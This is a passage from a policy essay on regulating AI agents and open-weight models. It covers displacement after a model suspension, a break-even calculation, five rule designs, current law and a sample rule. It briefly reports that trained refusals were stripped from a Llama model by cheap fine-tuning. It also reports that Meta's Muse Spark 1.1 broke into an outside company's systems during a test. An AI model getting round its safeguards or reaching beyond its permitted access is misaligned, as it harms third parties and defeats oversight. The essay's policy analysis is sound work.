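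A sudden restriction in June 2026 offers a rough natural experiment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June to comply with US export controls. It restored access nearly three weeks later, on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of OpenRouter data, found that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the release to 17.6 per cent two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from almost nothing to 6.7 per cent.

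The study concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but its own figures make that doubtful. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, which all publish open weights, together lost 9.3 percentage points, three times as much as Anthropic. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 during the suspension, and a good new model attracts users whether or not a rival is available. Some of Anthropic's customers went to another closed lab instead. In July, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable would stay on Anthropic's subscription plans.

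All of this traffic went through hosted services. A customer who swapped Claude for GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter still had an account that somebody could close. The data don't include models run on private machines, so they don't measure the move to those models, which matters most for tethering.

A restriction clearly pushed Hugging Face to a self-hosted model, GLM-5.2, after the July attack. The company's head of machine learning told CNBC that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 had got in the way (reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). Governments have a different reason to hold their own copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises states that depend on foreign models to keep weights they have lawfully obtained, and the means to run them, in case another country cuts off their access. Identity checks may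 therefore drive away fewer people than blunt filters and unpredictable shutdowns.

### How much displacement cancels the benefit

In the two-risk formula, halving p (the risk from tethered agents) from 10 to 5 per cent brings no net benefit if q (the risk from untethered agents) rises from 5 to 10 per cent. Working out how much of the danger would have to move to untethered agents helps show whether such a rise is likely.

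Let s be the share of the danger from closed-model agents that leaves because of the rule, and let k be how many times more dangerous it becomes after leaving. For small risks, simple addition is accurate enough. The agents that stay contribute 5(1 − s) points, those that leave contribute 10ks, and the agents that were already untethered contribute 5, as before. The rule breaks even when the sum equals the original 15 points:

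5(1 − s) + 10ks + 5 = 15, so s = 1 / (2k − 1).

| Danger after leaving, compared with before the rule (k) | Share of the danger that must leave to cancel the benefit (s) |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 3 times | 20% |
| 5 times | 11% |
| 10 times | 5% |

If agents are no more dangerous after they leave (k = 1), the rule breaks even only when all of them go. k is hard to guess. Moving to an open model usually means a weaker model, which lowers k, but also fewer refusals and perhaps no monitoring, which raises it. For a careless owner whose agent needs a strong model, k might be close to 1. For someone who wants help with a pathogen and keeps getting refusals, it could be very large.

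The Fable suspension gives a rough idea of s. Anthropic's traffic fell by 5 per cent, and its share of a growing market fell by 15 per cent of its former size. If a rule drove out 5 per cent of the danger, k would have to be about 10 to cancel the benefit, and if it drove out 15 per cent, k would have to be about 4. An identity check is milder than a complete suspension but more selective. People with something to hide are the most likely to leave, so losing one per cent of customers could drive out a fifth of the danger.

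The objection that dangerous users have already downloaded open models and the objection that a tethering rule would drive them to do so partly undermine each other, since a new rule can't drive users to models they already have. If many dangerous users are still using closed models, perhaps because those are better or more convenient, then tethers do reach them.

### Five ways to write the rule

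| Design | Whom it reaches | Cost to lawful users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on closed-model companies only | Their customers and, if the rule says so, their internal agents | Identity checks, stored records, wrongly refused requests | Users switch to an open model on any host |
| Duties on cloud, payment and identity firms, whatever the model | Anyone who rents chips or moves money | Wider surveillance, and exclusion of people without papers | Private hardware, foreign hosts, cryptocurrency |
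| Limits or staged release for strong open weights | Developers who obey the publisher's government | Later access, or none | One foreign publisher goes ahead |
| Safeguards trained into the weights | Everyone who uses the unaltered model, and some who alter it | Gaps in legitimate knowledge | Fine-tuning |
| Verified hardware | Owners of new chips, including self-hosters | Dearer chips and regular check-ins | Old and smuggled chips |

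A duty on closed-model companies is the simplest to enforce because there are few of them. But each extra burden on their customers gives open models a small advantage. A duty that applies to the service, whether the model is open or closed, avoids much of this problem. If a cloud company must run the same check on a customer who rents processors for Kimi K3 as Anthropic runs on a Claude customer, the customer can't avoid the check by switching models. He can still avoid it, but only by buying hardware or finding a host in another country.

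#### Staged release

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously. Models for research and business would require registration, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them. An independent body would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a company couldn't put a powerful agent in the lowest tier by calling it educational.

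*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the decision to publish weights should depend on credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It notes that one company can currently freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A strict version of either test might block every capable open model. Toh and Jain would test whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, and no safeguards survive enough of it. A lenient version might block nothing, because a developer can argue that its model adds little to what people already have. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that DeepSeek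 and Moonshot had already published models that performed comparably.

Whether withholding weights helps depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models attackers and defenders who look for substitutes while a developer holds a model back. On his baseline assumptions, which aren't measurements, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take 1.43. After a year, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute, so publishing on the first day would have helped a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also have helped nearly all the opportunists, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey finds that each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

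One of these policies gives chosen defenders the model first and publishes the weights later. Defenders gain a head start only if they finish patching before the weights are published and before attackers find a substitute. Under Commey's assumptions about attackers, with a six-month window and defenders who need six months on average, this happens about 52 per cent of the time. Doubling the window raises the figure to 64 per cent, while halving the time defenders need instead raises it to 74 per cent. Helping defenders patch faster may therefore be more effective than a longer embargo.

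#### Trained-in safeguards

Trained refusals are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. A developer may do better to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering out an entire scientific field seems to survive tampering better than filtering out a tendency such as rudeness. But results are inconsistent, and one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

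Neither method is a tether, since a model without virology knowledge can still be run anonymously. But data filtering looks promising for biology, though less so for hacking, because a model that can't recognise an attack is of little use to a defender.

#### Verified hardware

Gomes would rather put safeguards in the chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, adds a small processor, in a tamper-proof casing, that can check whether a chip is complying with a rule and report the result without revealing the owner's data. He suggests first requiring that chips keep signed records of large training runs, that the strongest models run only as registered copies, and that chips check in periodically. A chip that missed a check-in would be able to do less, but would not shut off at once. Machines with no internet connection could use a licence renewed by hand.

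This is the only one of the five designs that could tether a model on a private server, but it is also the furthest from being ready. Existing chips, which lack the new parts, will keep running for years, and the scheme needs the cooperation of a handful of companies, especially NVIDIA and the manufacturer TSMC. Gomes's thresholds would also exclude most models that fit on a home graphics card. That may be sensible, since he warns that too strict a rule will push people towards ungoverned hardware.

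### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating strong open-weight models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has to assess and reduce that risk. Publishing the weights doesn't remove this duty. Article 53 excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

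The Act does much less about what happens after a download. Gomes notes that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computing to count. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code of practice is based on the understanding that developers can't easily monitor open models after release, and it focuses on safeguards and documentation beforehand. None of this creates a way to trace or stop a downloaded copy.

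In July 2025 the same three found no enforceable American rules specifically on open-weight models. Britain had no specific framework either. China's 2023 measures for generative AI covered both open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The United States has since used export controls to make a company withdraw a closed model, Fable 5, within days. It has no equivalent power over copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have.

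By August 2026, the US government had a voluntary safety review for new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says little is known about the review except that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

### The industry letter and the case for review

On 24 July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not. By 2 August there were 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic said it supported open-weight models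 that lack dangerous capabilities.

The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. They add that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, and ask the government to fund shared computing and testing tools, avoid premature restrictions, and base protections on demonstrated harms.

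Hugging Face's experience in July supports the point about defenders. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because people can test published weights but can't read them line by line like source code. Many of the signatories also stand to gain. Taboga observes that a company that controls one part of an industry benefits when the parts next to it become cheap, and NVIDIA sells chips to people who run free models. Their interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, and closed labs have just as much to gain from restrictions.

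MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think this is a reason to exempt them from safety review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would make no sense to test version 1.2 less thoroughly than version 1.1. He would make the review mandatory and ban any model that failed it.

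MacCarthy's critics reply that a ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. He answers that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's computers, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the kind of sites that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary firms wouldn't go. His case is good for the largest models, since hardly anyone can run them without a cloud company. It is weaker for a model that fits on one graphics card, because a single copy on a foreign website is enough to keep it available. He acknowledges the problem of foreign jurisdictions and hopes for an agreement with China.

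The two sides are closer than they sound. Most of the letter would be compatible with a review that published its results and blocked only models that failed a specific test. They still disagree about whether the government should have to wait for a harm to occur before it acts. Waiting may be tolerable for software flaws, but it's much harder to defend for pathogens, because one failure could do enormous harm.

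### Judging a sample rule

Suppose a government proposes the following:

1. Any company that serves a model above a set score on hacking tests, whether the weights are open or closed, verifies the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, and can suspend them.
2. Cloud companies run the same check on anyone who rents eight or more data-centre processors.
3. AI labs monitor their internal agents continuously, keep someone on duty who can stop them, and tell victims within three days of finding a break-in.
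4. Security staff can register in advance for looser filters. Customers can appeal against suspension, and officials need a court order to demand one.

Everyone else carries on as before, and downloading a model remains legal.

The rule covers a lab's own agents, customers of closed models, and people who run the largest open models on rented machines. It does not cover people who run smaller models on a graphics card at home, or organisations with their own servers.

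The rule should drive few users to open models. Most customers would notice no change, and those who did couldn't avoid the check by switching to Kimi K3 on an American cloud. A company in Hugging Face's position would have less reason to leave, because it could register before an attack. The rule is weakest against foreign hosts. A customer could send requests to Moonshot's own service, which could still close the account but might not be subject to Western courts. If customers who switched to foreign hosts became three times as dangerous, those responsible for a fifth of the danger would have to switch before the rule's benefit disappeared. That seems unlikely under so narrow a rule, though nobody has the data to rule it out.

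The calculation also assumes that the rule halves p. Only the third clause makes that assumption at all plausible for agents inside labs. The first two clauses mainly keep the newest hacking abilities away from anonymous customers until open models catch up, which is worthwhile only if defenders use that time.

The government should raise the threshold score once a model that runs on a home computer passes the hacking test, because an identity check for that level of ability then only annoys honest people. The rule also does very little about biological weapons. Data filtering and compulsory screening of DNA orders would work better against those.

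On these tests, the sample rule is worth adopting to guard against hacking and to monitor the labs' own agents. It would probably not be worth adopting if it applied only to closed models or required identity documents from every user. The government should start measuring traffic to foreign hosts before the rule takes effect, to tell whether customers are leaving. If many are, it should loosen the identity checks first and keep the third clause, because monitoring a lab's internal agents gives customers almost no reason to go elsewhere.
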